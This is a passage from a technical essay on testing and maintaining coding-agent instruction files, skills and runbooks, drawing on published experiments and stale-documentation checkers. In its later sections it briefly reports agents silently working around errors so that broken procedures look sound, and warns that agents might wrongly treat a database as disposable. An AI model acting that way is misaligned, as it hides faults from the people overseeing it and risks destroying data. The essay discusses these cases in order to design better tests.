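Leaving out one feature at a time is practical for an advertising model because engineers can score each retrained model on a huge number of logged clicks at once. An agent trial, however, is a full session that takes minutes, costs money and usually yields a single success or failure.

Suppose agents in the invented repository succeed in 80% of their tasks, and the team wants to know whether removing an entry changes that by 5 percentage points. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of runs needed with the entry, and again without it:

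(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen risks. The product 0.8 × 0.2 measures how much results vary by chance when the success rate is 80%.

The same runs with the full store can be used in every comparison, but each of the 200 entries needs its own 1,000 runs without it. That makes 200,000 runs, or about eleven years at 50 sessions a day. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, a run with an instruction file written by developers cost $0.54 on average with GPT-5.2 and $1.30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those prices the test would cost between $108,000 and $260,000.

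Even then, if none of the 200 entries made any difference, about ten would still seem to matter, because each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm. Reducing the risk of any false alarm across all 200 tests to 5% would raise the number of runs needed to about 2,600 per condition. Detecting a 1-point change takes 25 times as many runs as detecting a 5-point change.

### Cheaper designs

A team can avoid most of these runs by giving up some information. The table compares four designs for the 200 entries at the less strict threshold.

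| Design | Runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each entry singly | 201,000 | Effects under 5 points |
| Remove ten groups of 20 entries | 11,000 | Good and bad entries that cancel out within a group |
| In each run, include each entry or leave it out at random | 2,000 | Entries that work only in combination |
| Build a task for each entry, and watch what the agent does in ten runs | 2,000 | Small changes in behavior, and whether the behavior helps |

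When removing a group lowers the success rate, the team can split the group in half and test each half, repeating until it finds the entry responsible. Keeping all 20 entries because the group did well would repeat the mistake of the bundled features. If removing a group makes no difference, the group might still contain an entry that helps and another that does equal harm.

The random design saves more because every run provides information about all 200 entries. Each entry is present in about 1,000 runs and absent from about 1,000, so the team can compare the two sets. But the agents always work with roughly half the store. If entries are as entangled as features in a machine-learning model, an entry's value in half the store could differ from its value in the full one.

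Choosing tasks that involve the entry does the most to reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a skill for making releases matters in one task in fifty, and agents succeed in 80% of those tasks with it and 30% without it. On an ordinary mixture of tasks, removing the skill lowers the success rate by 1 percentage point, which would take about 25,000 runs per condition to detect. If every task is a release, about 15 runs per condition are enough.

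The team can manage with even fewer runs if it records the behavior that the entry is supposed to change, since behavior can shift a great deal when the success rate barely moves. Agents nearly always used the old path when given pyflow's stale test command and never when given the corrected one. Five runs with each version would reveal a difference that large. The agents studied by Gloaguen and colleagues used uv, a tool that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Such counts show that agents follow an entry, but finding out whether following it helps may still take many runs.

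The tasks also have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on real pull requests from three repositories, 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. Each agent did every task three times without AGENTS.md, three times with it and three times with a set of wiki pages to consult. On most tasks an agent either always passed or always failed, so those tasks could not show an effect from changing the instructions. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six gave mixed results for only one of them, so a team that uses both has to select tasks for each separately.

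Khatri estimated by simulation that detecting a 10-point change takes between 120 and 200 tasks, and concluded that repeating the same tasks barely helps. Repeats helped more than that in the simulated example, where increasing them from three to ten on 17 tasks raised the chance of detecting a 15-point change from 13% to 58%. That still leaves a 42% chance of missing the change.

A team should not use any of these designs to decide whether to keep a rule that guards against a rare disaster. If agents delete a production database in one session out of ten thousand, a rule against it would show no benefit in any practical number of ordinary runs. The team can test such a rule only with a task designed to lead the agent to break it, run in a copy of the system where breaking it does no harm.

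### Removing the whole file

The simplest ablation removes the entire instruction file, because it requires only one comparison. Gloaguen and colleagues did this with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular projects. Each agent attempted the 138 tasks once without a file, once with a file it had generated, and once with the developers' file. The SWE-bench Lite projects had no developer-written files, so the agents attempted those tasks only without a file and with a generated one.

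| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

The percentages are the share of the 138 tasks that were solved. Generated files lowered the average by about 2 percentage points, and developers' files raised it by 2.4. Either change could be due to chance. With 552 runs in each condition, the experiment was too small to confirm a 2.4-point improvement, so a small benefit is still possible. Developers' files did better than generated ones, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). All four models are older than those in the experiments on stale entries.

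The increase in cost was clearer. Generated files made the runs 20% more expensive on the popular projects and 23% more on the others, and developers' files added about 19% on average across the four agents. Gloaguen and colleagues found from the logs that the agents had followed the instructions. The agents ran more tests, read more files and used more of the project's own tools. Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. The researchers conclude that a file should contain only what an agent needs and cannot find elsewhere in the repository.

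They also tested the contents by having a model remove one category at a time from the generated files, then giving the reduced files to GPT-5.2.

| What they removed | Success, 138 tasks | Cost per task | Success, SWE-bench Lite | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.1% | $0.47 | 54.4% | $0.33 |
| Testing | 66.7% | $0.37 | 57.7% | $0.28 |
| Overview | 62.3% | $0.40 | 54.2% | $0.30 |
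| Tools and setup | 63.8% | $0.48 | 53.7% | $0.27 |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. But a test on 138 tasks can reliably detect only changes of roughly ten points or more, so the drop of nearly six points without the overview may be real. Removing the testing section produced statistically significant savings on both sets of tasks, 21% and 16%. It takes far fewer runs to detect a difference in cost than in success, because each run gives a dollar amount, not just a pass or fail.

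Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favorable result with a different measure. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 124 tasks based on merged pull requests in 10 repositories, once with the repository's AGENTS.md and once without it. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. Input tokens did not change significantly. They did not test whether the code was correct, but they inspected 50 of the tasks by hand to check that the agent had made real changes and had not given up early.

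### Why the two results can both hold

The findings do not conflict on success, because only Gloaguen and colleagues measured it. An agent can finish sooner without solving more tasks. Khatri's experiment supports this, since neither agent passed noticeably more often with the instructions. When Khatri inspected tasks that the agents had narrowly failed, the cause was usually the programming itself. In one, the agent needed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. A description of the repository would not have prevented that mistake.

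The results on effort are harder to reconcile. Lulla and colleagues found that Codex produced less output with an instruction file, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 in Codex took more steps and used about 20% more reasoning tokens with instruction files written by developers. The models are closely related, so the difference probably comes from the files and tasks. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered the project's conventions, architecture and purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues had no such limits, and one of their tasks corresponded to a change of 1,973 lines.

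Khatri suggests another explanation, that the two groups happened to choose tasks that were informative for different agents, one for Codex and the other for Claude. This does not fit well, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two models.

One of the repositories Khatri tested, the compiler opshin, has an AGENTS.md file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per task on average, compared with 3.7 times without any instructions, and its running time fell by about a quarter. In a second repository, where the tests were fast and there was little to warn about, instructions made Claude Code slower. The opshin result rests on five tasks and Khatri calls it exploratory, but the comparison suggests that whether a file saves time depends on the project.

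Opshin's warning about tests kept the agent from running ones it didn't need, while the testing sections of the generated files made agents do more work for no measurable gain in success. Comparing a whole file with no file measures only the combined effect of its entries, so a file that shows no overall benefit may still contain a useful line like opshin's. A team can look for such lines by testing entries in groups and recording each run's time and cost as well as whether it succeeded.

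## Keeping runbooks and other procedures working

A team can test a procedure by carrying it out and seeing whether it works. This is more direct than finding out whether a warning about slow tests is worth keeping, which requires comparing many sessions with and without the warning. If nobody tests a procedure deliberately, an engineer may first discover a wrong step in the middle of an outage.

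### What a runbook contains and how it drifts

*TSG Suggester* (Pan, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of Microsoft's troubleshooting guides. A guide states the problem, lists its symptoms, gives diagnostic steps (usually queries on the service's logs, with the expected output), explains how to fix the fault, and names whom to call if that fails. Google calls its runbooks playbooks and normally writes an entry for each automatic alert. According to Google's *On-Call*, an entry explains how serious the alert is and suggests ways to investigate and repair the fault. Runbooks often fall short of this. GitLab's *Alert Playbook Management* says the company's own runbooks tend to describe architecture or link to unrelated information, and don't help much with troubleshooting.

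Suppose the team behind the invented repository has a procedure for restoring its billing database:

1. Find the newest backup in the `billing-backups` folder.
2. Create an empty database.
3. Load the backup with `restore-db`.
4. Check that the `invoices` table is complete.
5. Switch the billing service to the new database.

Over the next year the team moves the backups, renames `restore-db`, and tightens its security rules so that the engineer on call can no longer create databases. The runbook's first three steps now fail. A program that looks for missing names would catch the first and third, but it would pass the second, which creates a database, because everything that step names still exists. Only running the step from the on-call engineer's account would reveal the problem.

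The last two steps had gaps from the start. The author knew roughly how many invoices to expect but never wrote the number down. The billing service also has to restart before it uses a new database. The author restarted it out of habit and left that out of the procedure. These gaps do no harm until somebody else follows the procedure.

### What engineers report about their guides

In *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a group at Microsoft used click records to match troubleshooting guides with the incidents in which engineers had opened them. They matched about 4,800 guides over four months. Six of these were used in more than 100 incidents each, but only 47% were used in two or more. The rest were used in one incident each, so engineers had only one chance in those four months to notice a wrong step.

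For the two most serious classes of incident, the mean time to mitigate was about 13 hours when an engineer had opened a guide and about 19 hours otherwise. Within the second of these classes alone, the figures were about 13 and 18 hours. These comparisons are observational. Teams write guides for problems they have seen before, and a familiar problem is probably quicker to fix even without a guide, so the six-hour difference may overstate how much time the guides save.

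Shetty and colleagues also classified 428 comments that engineers had left on 394 guides. Of these, 367 came with a thumbs-down.

| What the comment was about | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Missing information, such as steps or examples | 32.2% |
| Broken links | 13.3% |
| Wrong or misleading information | 11.2% |
| Hard to read | 10.3% |
| Hard to use, for example badly formatted | 10.1% |
| Empty page or placeholder text | 7.2% |
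| Outdated content | 6.5% |
| Not relevant to the reader's problem | 4.0% |
| Other | 5.1% |

Only 6.5% of the comments called a guide outdated, but the share caused by drift is probably larger. Many links break because somebody moved the page, and others return "403 forbidden", often because permissions have changed. An engineer who reports that a step didn't work seldom knows whether it ever worked. If every broken link and every wrong statement had once been right, drift would account for 31% of the comments, so the true share is between 6.5% and 31%.

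Missing information and empty pages together make up 39.5%, more than drift could explain even at the upper limit. As in the study by Aghajani and colleagues, the most common complaint is about something an audit of the text would miss. The comments probably understate how often commands fail silently, though, because engineers can't report failures they don't notice.

Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, argues that playbooks with too much detail are hard to maintain and search, and that people often add the detail for fear of missing something. A team could favor steps a newcomer would not guess, such as restarting the billing service, over general advice that any engineer knows.

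Another response to the gaps is to have a model write the guides. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) generated guides from engineers' discussions during past incidents. To prevent invented commands, it required every command to match an engineer's comment character for character. A match shows that someone once wrote the command, but the system never runs it to check that it works now. Of the 26 engineers who rated the results, 61.5% were positive about clarity, but only 42.3% about factual accuracy and 23.1% about completeness. None of the 13 who answered a question about adopting the guide for their own alerts said they would.

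### Guides that an agent can follow

Engineers fill gaps in a guide from experience, which an agent may lack. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025; final version 2026) examined what this means for automation. Two people labeled the defects, line by line, in 92 frequently used guides from nine Microsoft teams. Most of the guides had 5 to 15 steps.

| Class of defect | Share of defects | Most common problem |
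|---|---|---|
| Clarity and precision | 37.4% | No description of the action, or a condition nobody can measure |
| Database instructions | 27.2% | Fixed values in a query, such as a time range |
| Data flow | 20.4% | A step needs a value from an unknown source |
| Presentation and structure | 9.9% | Poor formatting |
| Control flow | 5.1% | The reader can't tell which step comes next |

Fixed time ranges are a form of drift that is easy to overlook. If an author pastes the query from last March's outage into a runbook, it still runs but returns data from March. An agent might then diagnose the wrong incident without seeing an error.

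Mao and colleagues built a tool, TSG Mentor, that uses a language model to flag these defects and suggest improvements. They tested it on the 92 labelled guides and counted a flag as correct if it gave the right class of defect and was within five lines of the labelled one. The tool found 78% of the defects, and 85% of its flags were correct. Because it works from the text of a guide, it can detect that a step doesn't name a database, but not that the database has since been renamed.

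The main system, StepFly, carries out the diagnostic steps in a guide. A model first converts the guide into a graph, where each step is a point and each connection has a condition, such as "if no deployment was under way, go to step 4". The guide's author reviews the graph. The model also turns each database query in the guide into a small program with blanks for values such as the region and start time. These programs help because the queries averaged 27 lines, and models that rewrote them from the guide sometimes dropped a condition or made syntax errors.

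When an incident starts, a scheduler reads the graph and gives each step to a separate agent. That agent receives the guide, the incident report and the earlier results, but may work only on its own step. In one guide for a drop in availability, the first agent finds the most frequent error in the logs. Later agents compare it with known problems, look for recent code changes, and check whether another service is the cause.

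Mao and colleagues tested the system on 80 past incidents covered by 15 guides. They counted a run as successful if the agents took the right path through the guide and reached the right conclusion.

| Model | StepFly | Single agent working from the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.9% |
| Grok-3 | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.4% | 61.3% |

All four models are older than those in the experiments on stale entries, and newer ones may need less help from a graph. The prepared queries already helped GPT-4.1 less than GPT-4.1-mini, adding 2.5 percentage points compared with 10.6.

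The success rates also depend on the quality of the guides. Experienced engineers had thoroughly revised all 15 before the test, and the single agents worked from the same revised guides. Mao and colleagues concluded from their earlier study that most guides were not ready for automation. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow a sound procedure, but not how often they would notice a faulty one.

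Microsoft also runs a prototype on live incidents hundreds of times a week. Mao and colleagues report that it cut the median time to mitigate by about 34%, but they give no details of the comparison. The prototype mainly reads logs and measurements, and an engineer reviews its conclusion before anyone changes the system, so the results provide little evidence about agents that carry out repairs.

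The graph and the prepared queries are also copies of the guide. If an engineer corrects a table name in the guide but nobody extracts the query again, the agent will keep using the old name. Mao and colleagues kept the graph small and left the full guide in place partly to make this upkeep easier.

### Scripts, rehearsals and scheduled tests

People who run large services have long tried to replace written steps with programs. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping such services running), describes the stages of this change for database failover, the switch to a standby copy when the main one fails. At first an engineer does it by hand. Next an engineer keeps a script in a personal folder, then the whole company shares a general script, and later the database comes with its own. Finally, the database detects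 the fault and switches over automatically.

Google's advertising databases went through most of these stages. A manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes. Manual failovers became impractical when the company moved the databases to a system that could relocate them once or twice a week, so engineers wrote a program that completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds. The program was also in constant use, unlike a script for a rare emergency.

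A script fails more visibly than a written instruction because the computer rejects a command that no longer exists, but it goes out of date in the same way. Google calls this "bit rot" and found it in the scripts that set up new clusters, the groups of machines in its data centers. Engineers maintained those scripts separately from the services they set up. Crucial scripts that ran only every few months were especially fragile, because errors could go unnoticed until the next run.

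Who maintained the procedures also mattered. Google's service teams at first ran their own setup scripts, which worked but took a long time. The company then gave the job to one specialized team. This was faster until the scripts fell behind the systems they configured, which were changing more than a thousand times a day. The specialized team did not know the services well, and broken scripts no longer caused problems for the service teams who did. Google eventually returned responsibility to the service teams. For a knowledge store, this suggests having the billing team maintain the billing skill, even if a central group maintains the software that runs the agents.

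Google's remedies included Prodtest, a set of tests that checked real services in a new cluster. The tests ran in a chain, so that if one failed, the tests that depended on it did not run, which avoided misleading results. When a team lost time to an unexpected fault, someone could ask for a new test to catch it. Engineers later paired each test with an automatic fix. They wanted every fix to be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once, so that a team could run its fixes every 15 minutes.

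Google later judged the pairing "deeply flawed". Some tests passed and failed at random, and some fixes were not idempotent, so a false alarm could trigger a fix that left the system in an inconsistent state. An agent that rewrites a skill whenever its test fails would run the same risk, because a brief network fault could lead it to change a correct step.

Rehearsals test people as well as runbooks. Google describes an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers role-play recent incidents and suggest how to resolve them. One new team practiced this way before taking over three services, and also worked through disaster scenarios during Google's annual disaster recovery training week. Google expects on-call engineers to update a playbook when its alert goes off, while the details are fresh. It also recommends regularly breaking parts of a system on purpose to find hidden faults.

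*The anatomy of a great playbook entry*, an engineer's personal blog post, also recommends role-play and updates after real incidents. The author thinks a full audit is best done once, to give all the playbooks the same structure. These methods find different errors. Engineers who talk through the billing restore might realize that nobody has mentioned the restart, but they would not discover that `restore-db` has a new name unless somebody typed it. The same post describes an outage that spread because a responder pasted an example command and pressed Enter before changing the machine names. Obviously fake names in the example would have prevented that, and an agent that copies commands literally needs the same protection.

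### Documents that run can fail too

Shetty and colleagues proposed turning Microsoft's guides into programs or Jupyter notebooks. A notebook is a document that combines text, pieces of code called cells, and the results of running them. The reader can run each step in the notebook, so it might seem less likely to become outdated than a page of instructions.

For *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from 264,000 GitHub repositories and ran about 864,000 of them. Only 24% finished without an error, and 4% reproduced their saved results. *1.4 Million Jupyter Notebooks* (2021), a blog post that quotes the study, lists the most common causes of failure as missing packages, data that others could not access, and cells that authors had run out of order or that depended on hidden state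 from earlier runs.

The 4% figure is the weaker of the two. A critic on Jupyter's own discussion forum objected to the strict definition of "same" and to running cells in the order the notebook recorded instead of from top to bottom. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that Pimentel and colleagues tried several orders in a follow-up about two years later, which raised the rate from 4.90% to only 15.04%.

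These numbers include both drift, such as a package change that broke a working notebook, and faults present from the start, such as a notebook that only ever worked on the author's computer. One run isn't enough to tell them apart. Either way, the notebook looks sound to a reader because the results of the author's last successful run still appear under the code. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) notes that researchers have since developed repair methods, some of which use language models. Someone still has to run a notebook to learn that it needs repair.

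A skill with code has the same weakness. Its scripts may fail the first time they are used in six months, even if they contain the right commands and sample output.

### Testing one skill

The billing restore illustrates what a regular test could look like. Suppose the team has corrected the five steps and saved them as a skill. The hypothetical routine below borrows the chained tests from Prodtest, but nobody has evaluated it.

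| Stage | What happens | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | A script confirms that the restore command exists, that the agent's account can read the backups and create a database, and that the target's name starts with `scratch_` | A renamed command, a changed permission, a live database as the target |
| Dry run | An agent in a fresh session follows the skill on the scratch database, and the last step prints the command to switch the service without running it | A dead link, a missing step |
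| Expected result | A script compares the number of restored invoices with a count saved alongside the backup, and checks that the newest invoice is less than a day old | An incomplete or outdated backup |
| Proof that something ran | The script reports an error if it compared no invoices | An empty test that looks like a success |

The last stage is there because the stale test command in pyflow appeared to succeed while testing nothing. A restore test could do the same if the backup folder were empty, because a loop over its contents would finish immediately without errors.

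The routine needs three results: passed, failed and not tested. If the agent's password has expired, the restore procedure may still be sound, so "failed" would send someone looking for a fault in the wrong place, and "passed" would be worse. The test program should treat "not tested" as an error, so that someone has to deal with it, and should not start the later stages.

A script could run every command in the skill more cheaply than an agent, but the agent is there to test the written instructions. It starts with no memory of how the team usually does things, so it is well placed to discover that the skill omits the restart, provided that the dry run starts a copy of the billing service against the scratch database. The skill's author restarted the service out of habit, so they would be a poor tester.

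But, as the experiments on stale paths showed, agents tend to work around errors without mentioning them. An agent that searched for the moved backups, found them and completed the restore would make a broken skill look sound. The test program should therefore compare the agent's log with the written steps. If the agent had to replace a step or add one that changes something, the skill fails the test, even if all the invoices were restored. The program can ignore commands that only read information, such as listing a folder.

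In Ghimire and Damian's audit, paths went stale at a rate of about 0.62 per 100 claim-months, excluding those that people corrected in the same commit. At that rate, the chance that a skill that mentions ten paths has at least one wrong path after three months without a test is 1 − e^(−0.0062 × 10 × 3), or about 17%. If the team tests the skill every week and repairs it at once, the chance is never more than about 1.4%.

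The true benefit could be smaller, because somebody might correct a path later without a test, which would reduce the 17%. It could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out renamed commands and changed permissions, for which no rate is available. Running the test weekly would cost between $28 and $68 a year, plus the scratch database, at the $0.54 to $1.30 that Gloaguen and colleagues paid for a run. A weekly restore by an engineer would take many hours, and few teams would keep it up.

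### Steps that stay untested

This test doesn't cover the whole procedure. In the billing example, the last step moves real customers to a different database, and the dry run confirms only that the agent can produce the command. The live account may lack a permission that the test account has. Giving the test agent the live permission would remove this uncertainty, but a faulty test could then switch customers to a scratch database.

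One way to avoid this is to perform the rare step routinely. If the billing team switched between two identical databases every month at a quiet hour, it would learn within a month that the step no longer worked. Frequent relocations exercised Google's database failover in this way. The approach suits steps that the team can quickly reverse, but it would be reckless for a step that deletes data.

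Preconditions need particular care before a destructive step. Google once configured a large storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automatic program took an unused first disk to mean that a machine held no data, and wiped every machine in the cluster. Other copies of the data prevented a loss. An agent can make the same mistake by inferring that a database is disposable because it has had no visitors for a week. A deliberate label, such as the `scratch_` prefix, is safer, though the script should also check a second sign, such as which account owns the database.

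Some steps are harmless but too slow or expensive to repeat every week. If the billing database holds ten terabytes, the team might test the restore on a small sample and do a full restore twice a year. Testing with the sample would reveal a renamed command but not that a full restore now takes nine hours, which could matter more in an outage. The skill can include the date of the last full test, so that an agent can ask a person before going ahead if the date is too old.

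Tests run by agents also don't give practice to the people who have to step in when an agent fails. Google warns that as automation takes over more of the daily work, operators lose fluency and their understanding of the system becomes less accurate. A Wheel of Misfortune session both corrects the playbook and gives an engineer practice. Even if an agent does the test restores, the billing team still needs an engineer to do one by hand occasionally, preferably someone who didn't write the skill.

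## Finding stale entries and getting them repaired

A team can run a skill every week to see whether its steps still work, but most entries in an instruction file are single names, facts and rules, which have no steps to run. If an entry names something in the code, a consistency checker can easily test whether it still exists. Somebody then has to correct the stale entry, which often happens late or not at all.

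### Looking for names that have disappeared

Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, built a checker called DOCER for README files and wikis. It looks for code elements, which are functions, classes, variables and other things with a name in the code. It works in three steps:

1. Extract every piece of text in the document that looks like a code element. DOCER does this with a list of search patterns, one of which matches names such as `ArrayList<String>`. It also takes any text between backticks, the marks that programmers put around code.
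2. Count how often each name occurs in the code at two points in the project's history. Only an exact match of the whole word counts. A file's own path counts as an occurrence too, because code seldom mentions where it is stored.
3. Compare the counts. A name that occurred at the earlier point and no longer occurs is stale. A name that occurs at neither point was probably an ordinary word, so DOCER drops it.

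For example, a wiki page for glog, Google's logging library, mentioned a setting called `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE`. In June 2018 a developer renamed the setting to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, and the number of times the old name appeared in the code fell from one to zero. After Tan and colleagues reported this and a second stale name, the maintainer deleted the page.

The choice of earlier point affects what the checker can find. Tan and colleagues used the document's last edit. If somebody edits the page after the name has left the code but overlooks the stale line, both counts are zero and DOCER drops the name. Pyflow's stale test command went through two such edits. Treude and Baltes used the document's first commit instead, which avoids this problem but misses names added to the code later. For example, if a team starts AGENTS.md in January, writes a function in March, documents it in April and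 deletes it in June, both counts are zero. Tan and colleagues also have a slower version that covers both cases by counting at every commit and flagging a name if any positive count comes before a zero.

The faster version found at least one stale reference in 28.9% of the most popular GitHub projects that had references to check. These references had been wrong for 4.7 years on average.

### DOCER on instruction files

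Treude and Baltes randomly sampled 356 repositories from 4,420 with instruction files, which gave them 612 files. DOCER extracted 29,454 candidate names, and 18,048 of these had been in the code when the instruction file was first committed. Of those, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared from the code. In the workflow tool dagu, for example, the developers had apparently renamed the function `runDAGs` while rewriting the interface. The stale names came from 82 repositories (23.0%), and most of these had only one.

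One of the two researchers then inspected 50 of the 230 names and judged 32 (64%) to be stale. Another 12 were false alarms, mostly common English words that had once happened to occur in the code, and 6 were unclear. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 50% to 76%.

The 23.0% figure therefore has two errors that work in opposite directions. False alarms make it too high. At least 42 of the 82 repositories had only one flagged name, and if 36% of those names were false alarms, about 15 repositories would drop out, leaving at most 19%. But the check also misses every name that developers documented after the first commit and later removed from the code, which makes the figure too low. There could be many of these names, because people mostly edit instruction files to add something. Nobody has counted them, so there is no reason to assume that the two errors cancel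 out. Treude and Baltes treat 23.0% as evidence that the method works on instruction files, not as a precise estimate.

If 64% of the 230 were genuine, about 0.8% of the names had gone stale. That is close to the rate in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, where Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of paths were wrong and that 44% of those had gone stale, or about 1.0% of all paths. The two studies used different methods and counted different things, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it makes a much higher rate unlikely for this kind of entry.

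A team that runs the check on each proposed change doesn't have to choose an earlier point to compare against. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023) describes a version of DOCER that checks pull requests. If merging one would leave an outdated reference in the documentation, the tool posts a comment. The developer can then correct the document or, if the comment is a false alarm, add the name to a list of exceptions to prevent it from recurring.

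In the invented repository, about 14 of the 22 paths that go stale in a year would still be in the store after the commit that breaks them. If 64% of the tool's warnings were genuine, it would give 14 correct warnings and about 8 false ones, which is a warning every two to three weeks. Few teams would find that a burden. The check would not find errors that were in the store before it was installed, so the team should first run the slower version over the whole history. The team should also look up every name when someone adds an entry, because the check detects paths that disappear and would miss one that never existed.

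### What other checkers can test

Treude and Baltes list four other families of checkers that might work on instruction files, but they have not yet tried them there. The first family, which includes iComment and @tComment, compares code comments with the functions they describe. @tComment checks Java comments about missing values and errors. The second family checks interface documentation, which tells programmers how to call a piece of software. Tan and colleagues mention DocRef, which reports mismatched names as errors, and FreshDoc, which replaces outdated names automatically. In a knowledge store, such a checker could compare a tool's description with the inputs the tool accepts.

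Of the other two families, one compares descriptions of a program's architecture with its actual structure, and the other compares installation instructions with the versions in the build settings. Tan and colleagues also mention Fraco, which looks for comments that would become wrong if somebody renamed something. A team could use the same idea to find entries that are likely to go stale and reword them beforehand.

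These tools all check descriptions, whereas *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the rules in an instruction file into programs. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. The model then sorts the rule into one of four kinds, and a coding agent writes a check for it. The examples below come from the instruction file of Microsoft's VS Code editor.

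| Kind of rule | Example | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Never compile with `npm run compile` | A small program intercepts the command and blocks it |
| Source code | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | A parser searches the code for the unwanted form |
| Architecture | Files under `workbench/` belong in one of four subfolders | A program examines the project's files and imports |
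| Architecture that needs judgment | Do not use another component's storage keys | A second model reads the change and can only give a warning |

Sharma tested ContextCov on 12 popular Python projects, using instruction files that a model had compiled from the projects' own guides and settings. The system produced 788 checks, which reported 5,435 apparent violations in the existing code. People reviewed a random sample of 384 of these reports and judged about 83% to be correct.

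In a second test, agents attempted 300 tasks. When the checks gave them feedback, 88.3% of their final changes had no violations, compared with 67.0% when they had only the file. Some of this gain was expected, because Sharma measured violations with the same checks that had been correcting the agents. The share of tasks solved, a measure independent of the checks, rose from 53.0% to 57.3%.

These checks make a stale rule harder to escape, because an agent can ignore a line about `print` but not a program that rejects every module without it. ContextCov also interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing tools throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma acknowledges that a violation may mean the rule needs updating, and argues that forcing developers to decide improves the instructions over time. That works only if a person looks at the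 blocked command, since an agent working alone may simply comply with the rule.

A team could instead use the same checks to look for stale rules, by running each check on the code from when somebody added the rule and again on the current code. This would automate the search through a project's history that distinguishes stale descriptions from goals.

### Entries that no checker reaches

A checker can pass a false entry if every name in it still exists in the code. For example, "The billing service sends invoices through the queue" becomes false when a developer replaces the queue with a direct call, but the service, the invoices and the queue may all remain. Tan and colleagues list this as one limitation of their method.

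Other entries aren't about the code, such as instructions about conduct ("ask before adding a dependency"), a customer's preferences, and the limits an outside company puts on its service. A rule can also become unnecessary, as the ban on running the billing tests in parallel did when each test process got its own database.

Checkers can also flag an entry that is still right. Tan and colleagues told one project that its documentation mentioned a setting that was no longer in the code. The maintainers replied that the document was correct because people with several versions of Python installed still needed the setting.

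Agents can find some of the errors that programs miss. When given Xu and Wu's sentence telling them to list every inconsistency between documentation and code, agents produced a report in all 160 runs. A convention such as whether to use `print` or `logging` is hard to check with a list of names, but an agent that reads the file and several modules can notice a mismatch. This check takes little extra work because the agent is already reading the code, but it covers only the parts of the store that current tasks touch. It also can't find a rule that has lost its purpose, since nothing in the code contradicts such a rule.

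### How long repairs take

A correct report of a stale entry doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Tan and colleagues reported 19 stale references to 15 active Google projects. Four projects responded positively, four replied that the reports were false alarms, and seven had not answered when the paper was written. Maintainers had fixed 5 of the 19 references.

Xu and Wu traced cases in busy projects with professional maintainers. After Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, one of its skills still described the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction for agents to skip React 19 patterns. The error took 13 days to correct. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction to update a deleted document.

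Maintainers eventually corrected all the errors in these examples, so the examples don't show how long a typical error lasts. The stale paths still unfixed at the end of Ghimire and Damian's study had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Company projects may do worse. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI tool configuration files had never changed after the first commit.

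An agent in the Codex case could also have hidden the problem by obeying the instruction. Creating the missing document would have made the path exist again, so a checker would have found nothing wrong.

Even a two-week delay adds up in a store that agents load all day. The table applies different delays to the 14 paths that go stale each year in the invented store and aren't caught at commit. It assumes that every entry loads in each of the 50 daily sessions and that nobody notices an error earlier.

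| When the correction comes | Average delay | Times agents read a stale path, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change merges | None | 0 |
| At a weekly check | 3.5 days | 2,450 |
| After as long as the Supabase skill took | 13 days | 9,100 |
| At a review every six months | 91 days | 63,700 |

Reading a stale path does harm only when the agent acts on it, so these numbers compare the schedules and don't estimate the damage.

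### Owners, review dates and shared editing

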